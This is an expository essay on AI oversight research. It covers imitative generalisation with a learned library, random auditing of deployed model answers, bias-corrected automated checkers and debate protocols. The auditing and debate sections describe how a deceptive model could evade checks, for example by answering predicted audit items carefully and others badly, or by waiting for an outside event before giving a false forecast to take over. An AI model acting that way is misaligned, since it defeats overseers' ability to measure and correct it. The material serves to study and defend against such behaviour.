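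His solution is to let Z grow to the size of a library and to use amplification or debate to produce both judgements. Two models might debate what to predict about x, assuming everything in Z is true. Each cites the passages that support its case, and the judge can ignore the rest of Z, provided that the losing side would have pointed out any passage that mattered.

The library, Z, might be trillions of words long, too long for anyone to write out. Christiano therefore proposed a second model, M, that represents it implicitly. In the simplest version, M receives a number i and returns the i-th word of Z. He thought this would probably be unworkable and preferred a tree, in which each complex idea refers to slightly simpler ones until the explanations are short enough for a person to read. M then only has to unpack one step at a time. The optimiser searches for the best library by adjusting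 a compact set of numbers, z, that determines which library M describes. Amplification trains M beforehand to propose the kinds of library that a person with AI help might consider.

Amplification or debate could consult D directly instead of relying on Z, but Christiano argues that they would still have to decide what to do with D, and do it at least as well as ordinary training does. When the answer depends on a pattern spread across the whole of D, the debaters might also have to work through billions of examples to settle a single question. With Z, they can do that work once and refer to the result.

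### The helpers are networks too

A commenter named jon_crescent raised a problem that could defeat the purpose of Z, which was to avoid relying on a network to generalise from D to D*. People can use a large Z only with the help of amplification or debate, and the helpers are also networks. If they learn to assist people with questions from D and then assist with questions from D*, they are generalising from one to the other. On the hardware questions, for example, a helper that had learned which passages matter for the old machines might keep citing those passages for the new ones.

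Christiano replied that developers should train one helper on both sets of questions, D and D*, or a separate helper for each, rather than train a helper on D and then run it on D*. This is possible because a helper's target is the judgement a person would reach with assistance, and people can make such judgements about questions in D* without knowing the outcomes. Amplification would start again from simple judgements about the new questions and work up to hard ones. The commenter accepted this.

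The same worry applies to M, since questions in D* might require parts of the library that no question in D used. Christiano suggested that judging Prior(Z) would bring those parts into training. Every extra claim makes Z less probable, so a model judging Z's plausibility has an incentive to look for unnecessary material and should at some point consult every part of the library. This argument is about incentives and gives no bound, and it relies on debate or amplification being sound.

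With the right training, then, the helpers need not generalise from D to D* by themselves. But their forecasts for D* can't be checked against known outcomes, as their forecasts for D can. When people and their helpers misuse the library on questions from D, the score falls because they assign low probabilities to what actually happened. If they misuse it only on questions from D*, the score won't reveal the mistake, and the final model will copy it.

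### Z and the network's own weights

Christiano later became less hopeful about the library. A trained network's weights are a compressed record of what it learned from D. To compete with the network, Z has to contain about as much, so he expected Z to be roughly the size of the weights. But he came to think that Z would also have to look much like them, and people can't read weights. He wrote that finding such a Z seemed really hard, and that it might be the original problem in another form. For the time being, he preferred to study an easier case in which a person has as much time as they need to examine a Z the size of the network.

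Barnes had already described a Z of this kind, consisting of a network and notes on what its parts do. The notes might say, for example, that one neuron responds to dogs' ears and another to huskies. People would judge the network and the notes together, which matters because a false note might not lower the score on D. If the notes called a snow detector a husky detector, labellers who relied on them would still label every photograph in D correctly. But the structure of the network could reveal the mistake. A person who saw that the supposed husky detector responded to snow, with no contribution from ears, coat or tail, would find the note implausible.

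An annotated network can also leave things unexplained when they are hard to explain. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. Written instructions would have to guide them through each picture pixel by pixel. With labelled detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats, they could do the task without knowing how the detectors work.

This makes the proposal similar to an older idea called Microscope AI, in which researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network on the task. Imitative generalisation would search directly for something people can understand, whereas Microscope AI tries to extract it from a finished network. Both face the difficulty that a human-readable version of everything a network has learned may not exist. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who with Christiano and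 Amodei first proposed debate, also thought that Z would probably end up as the weights in some form. It asks whether imitative generalisation then becomes a kind of Microscope AI.

If people can understand only part of what the network has learned, their reference answers will miss the rest. Developers could still bound how often a model departs from those answers, but the model would be less capable than one trained directly on D.

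### How plausible is a library?

Even if people could use a very large Z, they would still have to estimate how probable it is. Irving, Shah and Hubinger discussed this problem in an April 2022 essay, "Learning the smooth prior", and *Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out their arguments. A person may need only a few relevant passages of Z to forecast one outcome, but they have to consider all of Z to estimate Prior(Z).

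On the most direct reading, Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true. If Z contains a thousand independent statements, each 99 per cent likely to be true, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the statements are either all true or all false, it is 0.99, more than 20,000 times as high. Prior(Z) therefore depends on how the statements are related, and a person can only think through the relations among a few statements at once.

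This would be manageable if each statement were related to only a handful of others, but Irving gave a reason to doubt that. Language models often represent sentences as points in a continuous space, so a small step from one point leads to a slightly different sentence. A series of small steps could turn the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf into the statement that ripe tomatoes are usually red. Each statement in the series is almost equivalent to its neighbours, even though the first and last are unrelated. The statements don't stop being related at any particular point, and a model could produce a great many of them between any two points.

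*Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues that did much the same with real sentences. The sentences in between were nearly always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic. But "i can't do it" was followed immediately by "i can do it". If a library contained two such opposites as outright claims, the probability that all its claims were true would be zero, however good the rest were.

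Irving's more modest hope was that people could judge every group of at most n statements, for some small n, and that a machine could work out Prior(Z) from their answers. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be exactly right. Consider these two sets of claims about one roll:

- It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4.
- It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3.

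In both sets, each claim has probability 1/2 and each pair of claims has probability 1/4. But the three claims in the first set are all true with probability 1/4, when the roll is 1, while the three claims in the second set can never all be true. Someone who knew only the probabilities of single claims and pairs could not tell the sets apart. A dishonest debater could cite those probabilities, all of them correct, to defend a self-contradictory library. Judging groups of three would solve this case, but similar examples exist for larger groups.

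In his original essay, Christiano suggested that people might find it easier to compare two versions of Z than to assign a probability to either one. This helps with the very small probabilities, but the comparison is still difficult. Even if two libraries differ in only one statement, the ratio of their probabilities depends on how well each version of that statement fits with the rest of the library.

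Shah responded that debate needs either a way to block arguments that misuse the assumption about small groups, or an assurance that such arguments always have a short rebuttal. Irving wanted to understand how the assumption fails, so that developers would know how large a margin for error to leave. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he added that better tools for interpreting neural networks would probably not avoid the problem, because people would still need some simplification to understand statistical knowledge on that scale. He saw two ways to be safe: either the errors from the simplification are smaller than the margin, or developers find a way to make the model act only on the part of its knowledge that people can interpret.

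## Checking answers at random during deployment

If people can work out a reference answer to any question, they can also check some of the answers a model gives in deployment. Hubinger called this property verifiability. Christiano had presented his proposal as a way to keep training and deployment data i.i.d., but Hubinger doubted that they ever fully are. A deceptive model's objective might depend more on its answers in deployment than on those in training, and this alone makes the two sets of inputs different. But if people can check any answer and they choose which ones to check at random, they get a representative sample of how the model behaves in deployment, whatever it was trained on.

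Hubinger thought that amplification alone lacks this property on unfamiliar questions, where the only standards for judging its answers are HCH and a human helped by the model being tested. Christiano's proposal adds a standard that people can consult, which is the answer a human gives with access to Z.

### A bound for a fixed batch

Take the company's million answers again, and suppose that K of the N answers are wrong. The staff draw n of them at random, never the same one twice. The first draw lands on a right answer with probability (N − K)/N. If it does, one right answer fewer remains, so the probability for the second draw is (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), which is slightly lower. The probability that all n draws miss the errors is the product of n such fractions, none of them larger than the first, so it is at most

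(1 − K/N)ⁿ.

This is the formula from the i.i.d. case, with K/N in place of the true error rate p. The limit of roughly 3/n for a sample with no errors still applies. If the staff check 3,000 answers and find no errors, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1,000 of the million answers, or 0.1 per cent, are wrong. If they find thirty errors, as in the original example, the limit is about 1.4 per cent, or 14,000 answers.

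The calculation requires no assumption about where the questions came from, because K is fixed, though unknown, and the only randomness is in the staff's draw. It holds even if the questions are related, their subject changed halfway through the month, or an adversary chose them.

A thousand errors could still all concern one topic, such as the security of the data centre. If the model got all 1,000 questions on that topic wrong, the draw would miss all of them about one time in twenty. The staff could sample the topic separately, but they would have to check about 240 of its 1,000 answers and find no errors to show that at most 1 per cent are wrong. Doing the same for a thousand topics of that size would take about 240,000 checks.

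### Conditions on the draw

The bound fails if the model can predict which answers the staff will check, because it could then answer those carefully and the others badly. The staff should also record each answer before they draw which ones to check. If they draw first, the model might detect the choice from something that arrives with the question, such as a different queue or an unusual delay. Drawing afterwards means someone may act on a wrong answer before the staff check it, which is tolerable only in a low-stakes setting.

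They must also finish checking every answer they draw. If they set aside the thirty hardest answers because nobody could judge them, the remaining 2,970 are no longer a random sample. The safe course is to count undecided answers as wrong, which here raises the limit from 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

The bound also doesn't cover next month's questions. A model that made no errors in September could get every answer wrong in October, so the staff must draw a new sample each month. Over a year this gives twelve bounds, each at 95 per cent confidence, and there is a fair chance that at least one is false. To be 95 per cent confident in all twelve, the staff would need about 5,500 clean checks a month instead of 3,000.

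Stopping when the results so far look good also invalidates the stated confidence level. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) avoids this with confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at every stopping point at once.

### The exchange between Hubinger and Shah

Shah replied to Hubinger that he couldn't see what verifiability added, since i.i.d. data also gives an average-case guarantee. He argued that whatever breaks the i.i.d. assumption in practice also undermines random checks, because a model might predict the random number generator or change its answers over time. Checks have the further problem that people's answers may depend on things like how hungry they are.

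Hubinger agreed that a predictable draw would defeat the checks, but he didn't think true randomness would be hard to get. He thought the checker could handle the other cases by rejecting any answer if its supporting reasoning depended on the date or on how hungry someone was.

Shah then brought up the COVID forecasts described in the previous section. Suppose the model follows the formula in Z until it notices a certain event in the outside world, then predicts a billion cases so that everyone hides at home while it takes over. He asked how verifiability would help. If the model was meant to show its work, that seemed to require some way of reading its internal reasoning. Hubinger said it did not, because amplification or debate can train a model to justify its answers. He added that a deceptive model has less freedom if it knows that people will check it at random than if they trust it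 because they believe the data are i.i.d.

Shah asked how this differed from using a validation set. Hubinger answered that the checks work even when deployment data differ detectably from training data. Shah pointed out that checking a random part of the deployment data splits it into two sets that are i.i.d. with respect to each other, so the ordinary theorem applies and he saw no need for a new term.

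By this point they agreed on most of the substance, including that the bound does not depend on the training distribution. Shah added that developers still want training data from the same distribution as the checks, because that makes the model do well on them. He said that the match between training and validation data is about capabilities, while the match between validation and deployment data is about safety. Hubinger agreed.

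Shah is right about the mathematics, which is the held-out bound with a random draw replacing the i.i.d. assumption. The change is still useful in practice because a company can carry out a random draw but can't make next year's questions resemble last year's. But random checks do not solve Shah's example. Once the event has happened, a false forecast counts towards K like any other error, but clean checks from before the event give no warning of that error. A later section returns to models that wait for a signal.

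The remaining issue between Hubinger and Shah was a second relaxation, which Hubinger proposed. He considered it as good as running the human procedure if the model's answer and justification convince the checker that the procedure would have given the same answer. This is never harder than running the procedure, because the checker can always work out an answer and compare the two, and it may be much easier. Shah objected that this seems to assume that whatever a human is convinced of is true. Hubinger shared the concern, but said that debate and amplification already rely on similar assumptions. He suggested training a model by debate and then running full debates on randomly chosen answers during deployment.

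A person checking a randomly selected answer can work out their own without seeing the model's, which prevents the model's answer from swaying them but limits the checks to questions people can answer. They can instead start from the model's justification, which lets them check harder questions but may lead them to accept a persuasive mistake.

### Correcting for mistakes in the check

Shah's hungry human is an example of a check that sometimes gives the wrong verdict. If the staff know how often that happens, they can correct for it. Let a be the false-reject rate, the share of right answers that the check rejects, and b the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes. "Right" here means matching the reference answer, and the check is some quicker and less reliable substitute for working that answer out. If a share e of all answers is wrong, the rejections come from two groups:

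1. The check rejects a share 1 − b of the wrong answers, which contributes e(1 − b).
2. It also rejects a share a of the right answers, which contributes (1 − e)a.

The total share of rejections is therefore r = a + e(1 − a − b), and solving for e gives

e = (r − a) / (1 − a − b).

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark other models' answers. This literature calls the marking model a "judge" even though no debate takes place, so "automated checker" is clearer here.

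Suppose the staff check 3,000 answers and reject 150, or 5 per cent. If a is 2 per cent and b is 20 per cent, the corrected error rate is 0.03/0.78, or 3.8 per cent. The sample then contains about 115 wrong answers, of which the staff reject 92 and pass 23. The other 58 answers they reject are right.

If a and b are known exactly, the margin of error on the 3.8 per cent is about 1 percentage point either way. In practice, the staff have to estimate a and b. If they do so from 500 answers known to be right and 500 known to be wrong, the margin grows to about 1.8 points by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. Running the check on all million answers would only reduce it to 1.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of a.

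Low error rates are the hardest to measure this way. If the false-alarm rate *a* is 2 per cent, the corrected estimate is zero or negative whenever the check rejects 60 or fewer of 3,000 answers. Such a threshold may rest on very little data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar, and estimated the false-alarm rate as 3.2 per cent from three mistakes in 94 pairs. Whenever the model marked less than 3.2 per cent of pairs as similar, the corrected figure became zero.

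### Blind spots

The correction assumes that the check catches the model's actual mistakes as often as it caught the mistakes used to measure b. Suppose that half of the wrong answers in the example concern the new hardware, and that the check passes all of these and 20 per cent of the rest. The real false-pass rate is then 60 per cent, and the same 150 rejections correspond to an error rate of 0.03/0.38, or 7.9 per cent, about twice the estimate. If all the errors concerned the new hardware, the corrected estimate would be zero or negative on average, however many errors there were.

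Something close to this extreme happened at a company that makes an agent for taking food and drink orders. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared the product's automated quality gate with a human review of the same 100 test conversations. The gate flagged none of them, whereas the reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects, so the correction could recover nothing. The main problem was that the company had built the gate to respond only to crashes and a few fixed tests. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that scored them wrote notes suspecting a bug in 125, but none of these notes reached the gate.

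The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the makers studied only their own product and the test conversations deliberately included many of the difficult situations in which the gate did worst. But if a check never reports errors, no formula can use its results to estimate how many there are.

A checker's blind spot can also change when the model being checked changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured an automated checker's error rates on one model's answers and reused them to compare that model with another. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 points. The checker was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, for which 1 − a − b was only 0.09. The formula divides by that quantity, so small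 mismatches in a or b have large effects.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of right answers changes, provided that the rates a and b stay the same. Fiedler's result suggests that a company should not assume they have stayed the same after retraining its model. It would have to measure both rates again, preferably for each major topic.

### Combining automated and human checks

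With a random sample of human checks from the batch itself, the staff can avoid relying on a and b. The method is prediction-powered inference, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) sets out for AI evaluation. An automated checker marks all million answers, people mark a random 3,000, and the estimated error rate is

human rejection rate in the sample + λ · (automated rate in the whole batch − automated rate in the sample).

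Suppose the automated checker rejects 5 per cent of the whole batch but 6 per cent of the sample. The sample probably has a higher share of bad answers than the batch, so the formula lowers the human figure by an amount that depends on the weight λ. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human checks. In the version called PPI++, the staff choose λ to minimise the margin of error.

For any fixed λ, the term in brackets averages to zero over all possible draws, so blind spots in the automated checker make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. In the comparison where the shared correction failed, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler concludes that all estimates deserve caution when the checker is that poor.

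The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between the automated and human verdicts. If the batch is much larger than the sample, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². With an error rate of 3.8 per cent and an automated checker whose a is 2 per cent and b is 20 per cent, ρ² is about 0.47. The 3,000 human checks then give the same precision as about 5,700 would without the automated checker, and the margin of error falls from 0.7 to 0.5 percentage points.

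The benefit almost disappears when errors are rare. If the model errs on 0.1 per cent of answers, the same checker raises about 25 false alarms for every error it catches. ρ² falls to about 0.03, so 3,000 human checks combined with the checker estimate the error rate only about as precisely as 3,090 human checks alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an automated checker is no more accurate than the model it checks, no method of correcting the checker's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions they measured in practice were smaller. The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to check them.

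Lee and colleagues asked when their correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. They tested seven language models as checkers on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini passed on an easier benchmark. Under their formula, the checker must be more accurate when the model makes fewer errors. A checker that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers must be correct about 85 per cent of the time when the model errs on half the questions, and about 99 per cent when the model errs on one in a hundred.

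The staff can get more from their time by checking doubtful answers more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each checked answer by one over its probability of selection, so an error in an answer that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked counts as 1,000 errors. Every answer needs some chance of selection, or errors in the excluded answers will never count. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* combines this weighting with limits that stay valid whenever the audit stops. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on AI evaluation of this kind still assumes i.i.d. data or a sampling plan fixed in advance.

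Checking doubtful answers more often does not improve the guarantee for the others. If 700 of the 3,000 human checks go to answers that the automated checker flagged, only 2,300 are left for the answers it passed. Even if those 2,300 contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate among passed answers is about 0.13 per cent, worse than the 0.1 per cent from an ordinary random draw. The automated checker helps find errors and estimate how many there are, but it can't replace human checks as evidence about the errors it misses.

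All these methods treat the human verdict as correct. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine. They disagreed about eight conversations, and in seven of those, one person had missed a real defect. More careful reviewers, or several per answer, would help catch such defects, but not errors that none of the reviewers can recognise.

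### Sending uncertain cases to people

The methods so far estimate how many answers in a batch are wrong. A company might instead want to know which automated verdicts it can accept. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a language model give a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and passes the remaining cases to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system abstains, and a person can take over. The method lowers the threshold as far as it can while a statistical test on human-labelled examples still shows that the accepted verdicts agree with people at the required rate.

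Jung and colleagues guaranteed more than 80 per cent agreement with people on a part of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached that level. Their method decided almost 80 per cent of the cases and used much cheaper models for some of them. The guarantee is an average over the decided cases, and it assumes that higher confidence goes with a lower risk of disagreement. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this assumption may not hold in practice, and trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

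Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of question. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) deals with choosing the best of several responses. Its method narrows them to a shortlist that very probably contains the one people prefer, then picks from the shortlist or abstains. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) deals with factual answers. When the model is unsure, it looks up evidence and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it flags the case for human review. The method limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

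These guarantees come from labelled examples, so they apply to deployment only if those examples represent it. Drawing the examples at random from the current batch would ensure that. But 80 per cent agreement allows one accepted verdict in five to be wrong, far too many for a company trying to confirm an error rate of 1 per cent. Abstentions are also a problem. If the system decided 80 per cent of a million cases, it would leave 200,000 for staff who have time for 3,000.

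## Debate and amplification as the check

Random checks can estimate how often a model departs from the reference answers, but this is its error rate only if those answers are right. For research questions that would take a person weeks, the reference answers have to come from amplification or debate. Theorists have proved that debate can expose wrong answers, under assumptions that have changed several times since 2018. For amplification, there is only simple arithmetic, whose result depends on how the questions fit together.

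### How errors add up in amplification

Suppose a person splits a question in two, splits each half in two again, and so on for ten levels. The full tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 questions. Let η be the chance of a fresh mistake at any one of them, meaning a wrong answer even though the subanswers were right. The person may have combined the subanswers badly, or the model may have failed to reproduce what the person would have said. If each answer needs both of its subanswers to be right, the chance eₖ of a wrong answer at height k satisfies

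e₀ ≤ η and eₖ ≤ 2eₖ₋₁ + η, so eₖ ≤ (2^(k+1) − 1) · η.

If η is 0.1 per cent, the limit for the top question is 2,047 × 0.001, or 2.047. No probability can exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. The calculation is a union bound, which adds the chance of each mistake and needs no assumption about how the mistakes are related. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in the tree would be 87 per cent.

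An η of 0.1 per cent is also what the staff could establish with 3,000 clean checks. To guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent at the top, they would need an η below about 1 in 205,000, which would take about 614,000 clean checks. Amplification never builds the tree, but errors accumulate in the same way, because each round of training copies a human who relied on the model from the previous round.

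Redundancy can stop the error from growing. Suppose each question has three subquestions, any one of which would settle it, and the person goes with the majority. The answer is wrong only if at least two subanswers are wrong or the person makes a new mistake, so eₖ is roughly η + 3eₖ₋₁². An error that starts at 0.1 per cent stays at about that level however deep the tree is, although ten levels now contain 88,573 questions. But the formula assumes that the three subanswers go wrong independently, and copies of one model probably share many of their mistakes. If they always went wrong together, the error would rise by η at every level and reach 1.1 per cent at the top. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest creating redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people.

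There is little evidence about η for real questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Checking a model against itself

Nobody can run HCH, so the staff have to get amplification's reference answers from a person helped by M, the model they are testing. If M is wrong about the new hardware, the person will pick up the error from M and give an answer that agrees with M's.

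This check still has some value. Suppose that people always split questions into easier ones until they can answer them unaided, and that the staff check questions from every level. A person can then recognise a false answer at the bottom without help. These checks measure η, the rate of fresh mistakes, but the error rate at the top may be up to 2,047 times as large. Suppose M gets one bottom question wrong in every tree, and each answer above it follows correctly from M's answers below. Only one question in 2,047 fails the check, yet the top answer may be wrong every time. With 3,000 random checks, the staff would miss the problem almost a quarter of the time.

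If the questions lead back to each other, even perfect agreement between the answers doesn't show that they are correct. For example, a person judging whether new machines are reliable might ask whether their test results are trustworthy. If the new machines ran those tests, that depends on whether they are reliable. Answering yes to both questions is consistent, and so is answering no to both.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

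Debate keeps errors from adding up by having an opponent look for them. Suppose Alice makes a claim and splits it into two subclaims. Her opponent, Bob, picks the one he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and after ten rounds the judge decides only the claim they have reached. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one subclaim must be false at every level, so Bob can keep the dispute on a false claim until the judge sees it. If her claim is true and she splits it correctly each time, Bob has no false subclaim to pick.

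Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem in 2018. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe that PSPACE includes many problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. For every question in PSPACE, the honest side has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does. The guarantee requires debaters with unlimited computing power, so that Bob always knows which subclaim is false.

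Complexity theorists had already shown that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient verifier of anything in PSPACE. But their proof relies on a full mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement. The debate theorem instead treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Proofs that still work with an oracle are said to relativise, and Chen and colleagues attribute the interest in using two debaters to this property.

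### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses prime numbers to explain the problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a fast test which shows that the number has factors without revealing them. Alice splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but neither of them knows which. To find out, they would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If Bob guesses, Alice splits the chosen range again. It takes about 1,000 rounds to get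 down to a single number, and the chance that Bob guesses correctly every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

The judge could run the same fast test here, but most research questions have no such shortcut. Letting Bob win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere wouldn't help, because he could then defeat any long argument, including a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscation arose without prompting in Barnes's experiments, so it is a practical concern as well as a theoretical one.

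### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids obfuscation by dropping the recursive splitting. Alice has to write out every step of an argument that people could check in full. Bob looks for a wrong step, and the judge examines only the step Bob disputes. Both debaters can work in polynomial time, and the honest one can win against any opponent.

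Human judgement is rarely a clean yes or no, so the protocol also has a version for uncertain judgements, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out in detail:

1. At each step, Alice reports the probability that a human would say yes.
2. The debaters jointly draw a random number, which neither can control, to turn that probability into a yes or a no.
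3. If Bob thinks a reported probability is wrong, he stops the debate.
4. The judge then collects many human answers to that one question and compares their average with Alice's figure.

An honest Alice defending a true claim wins with a probability of at least two thirds. The argument also has to be K-Lipschitz, which means that shifting every human probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. Even for K = 1, the proof's constants require about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect an error of 1 in 600. Better constants might reduce this number a lot. More importantly, it doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

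The main drawback is the length of the argument. A binary tree with 30 levels has more than a billion claims at the bottom, and Alice would have to write out an argument on that scale. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that, for a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

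Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, still splits the claim into subclaims but gives Bob an easier job. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward in proportion to his error.

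Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice can do no better than pick one at random. It is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, and she earns almost nothing. If Alice knew the answers, she could point to Bob's errors and collect the rewards.

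For this to work, true arguments must survive Bob's doubts, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require them to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of changing, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, even if the changes are coordinated. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three new co-authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

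The theorem has two parts, where d is the number of rounds:

- If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1).
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that holds her average payoff to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is now a small number that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

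If Alice's average payoff is close to 1/ρ^(d+1), then P must be close to 1. A developer can therefore tell from the payoff whether the debates are producing correct answers. The second part doesn't require stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims that have only fragile support.

The guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones in two ways. It holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice may still win with a false claim on some of them. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice fixes her strategy first and Bob chooses the best reply to it. A reply that works against one of Alice's strategies may fail against another, so Bob has no single strategy that is always safe.

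The conditions are also demanding. To guarantee that Alice is wrong on fewer than 5ε of the questions, the assumptions about her knowledge and her arguments may each fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of them, where d is the number of rounds. If ε is 1 per cent and ρ is 4, each assumption may fail on about one question in 26,000 with three rounds, and one in 420 million with ten. Both debaters must also come within the same margin of their best possible payoff, and whether training can achieve that is a separate problem. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

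### Stable and unstable claims

A protocol published in October 2026 restores the stronger kind of guarantee for the same class of stable problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob choose subclaims at random:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Her subanswers must imply her main answer.
2. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the subanswers. If its sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
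3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more.
4. They repeat this for d levels, and the judge decides the last claim.

Bob gives each subanswer i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, choosing the weights to minimise their total while ensuring that any set of subanswers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The minimum total is the sensitivity, known as fractional block sensitivity. Bob then draws subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by this total.

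The proof is short. Suppose that Alice's main answer is wrong and that she has passed the sensitivity test.

1. The correct subanswers would lead to the correct conclusion, so reversing all of Alice's wrong subanswers would overturn hers.
2. Her wrong subanswers therefore have a total weight of at least 1, out of at most ρ for all of them. Bob draws a wrong one with a probability of at least 1/ρ.
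3. The debate then continues on another wrong claim, and the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the judge faces a wrong claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ.

As an example of a stable claim, suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a certain statistical assumption, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 she counted do not. A random draw from the 66 finds one of these about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one wrongly counted paper is enough to overturn the majority, and a random draw finds it one time in 50. The table also includes a claim that needs all 99 of its parts to be true. The last column assumes the same sensitivity at each of three levels.

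| Alice's claim | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Debates needed to catch a lie 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the assumption | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 174 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 of 50 | 50 | 374,000 |
| All 99 components are sound | 1 of 99 | 99 | 2.9 million |

In the third case, a judge could check all 970,299 bottom claims with less effort than the debates would take. In the first case, holding 174 debates instead saves a great deal of effort. The relative saving grows as the arguments get deeper, because the number of bottom claims grows as 99ᵈ and the number of debates only as ρᵈ. Even so, there can be too many debates to hold. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the judge would need about three million for one question.

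Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. If human judgement is a black box and the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, any checker that is right 95 per cent of the time needs at least 0.9ρᵈ human judgements. This bound holds even if the checker sees the entire argument and has an honest debater on its side. To beat it, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

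The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does. Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. The guarantee is worst-case, but it applies only to debates that actually take place and are repeated as often as the sensitivity requires. If a company trains a model through debate and then uses its answers without debating them, it doesn't cover those answers.

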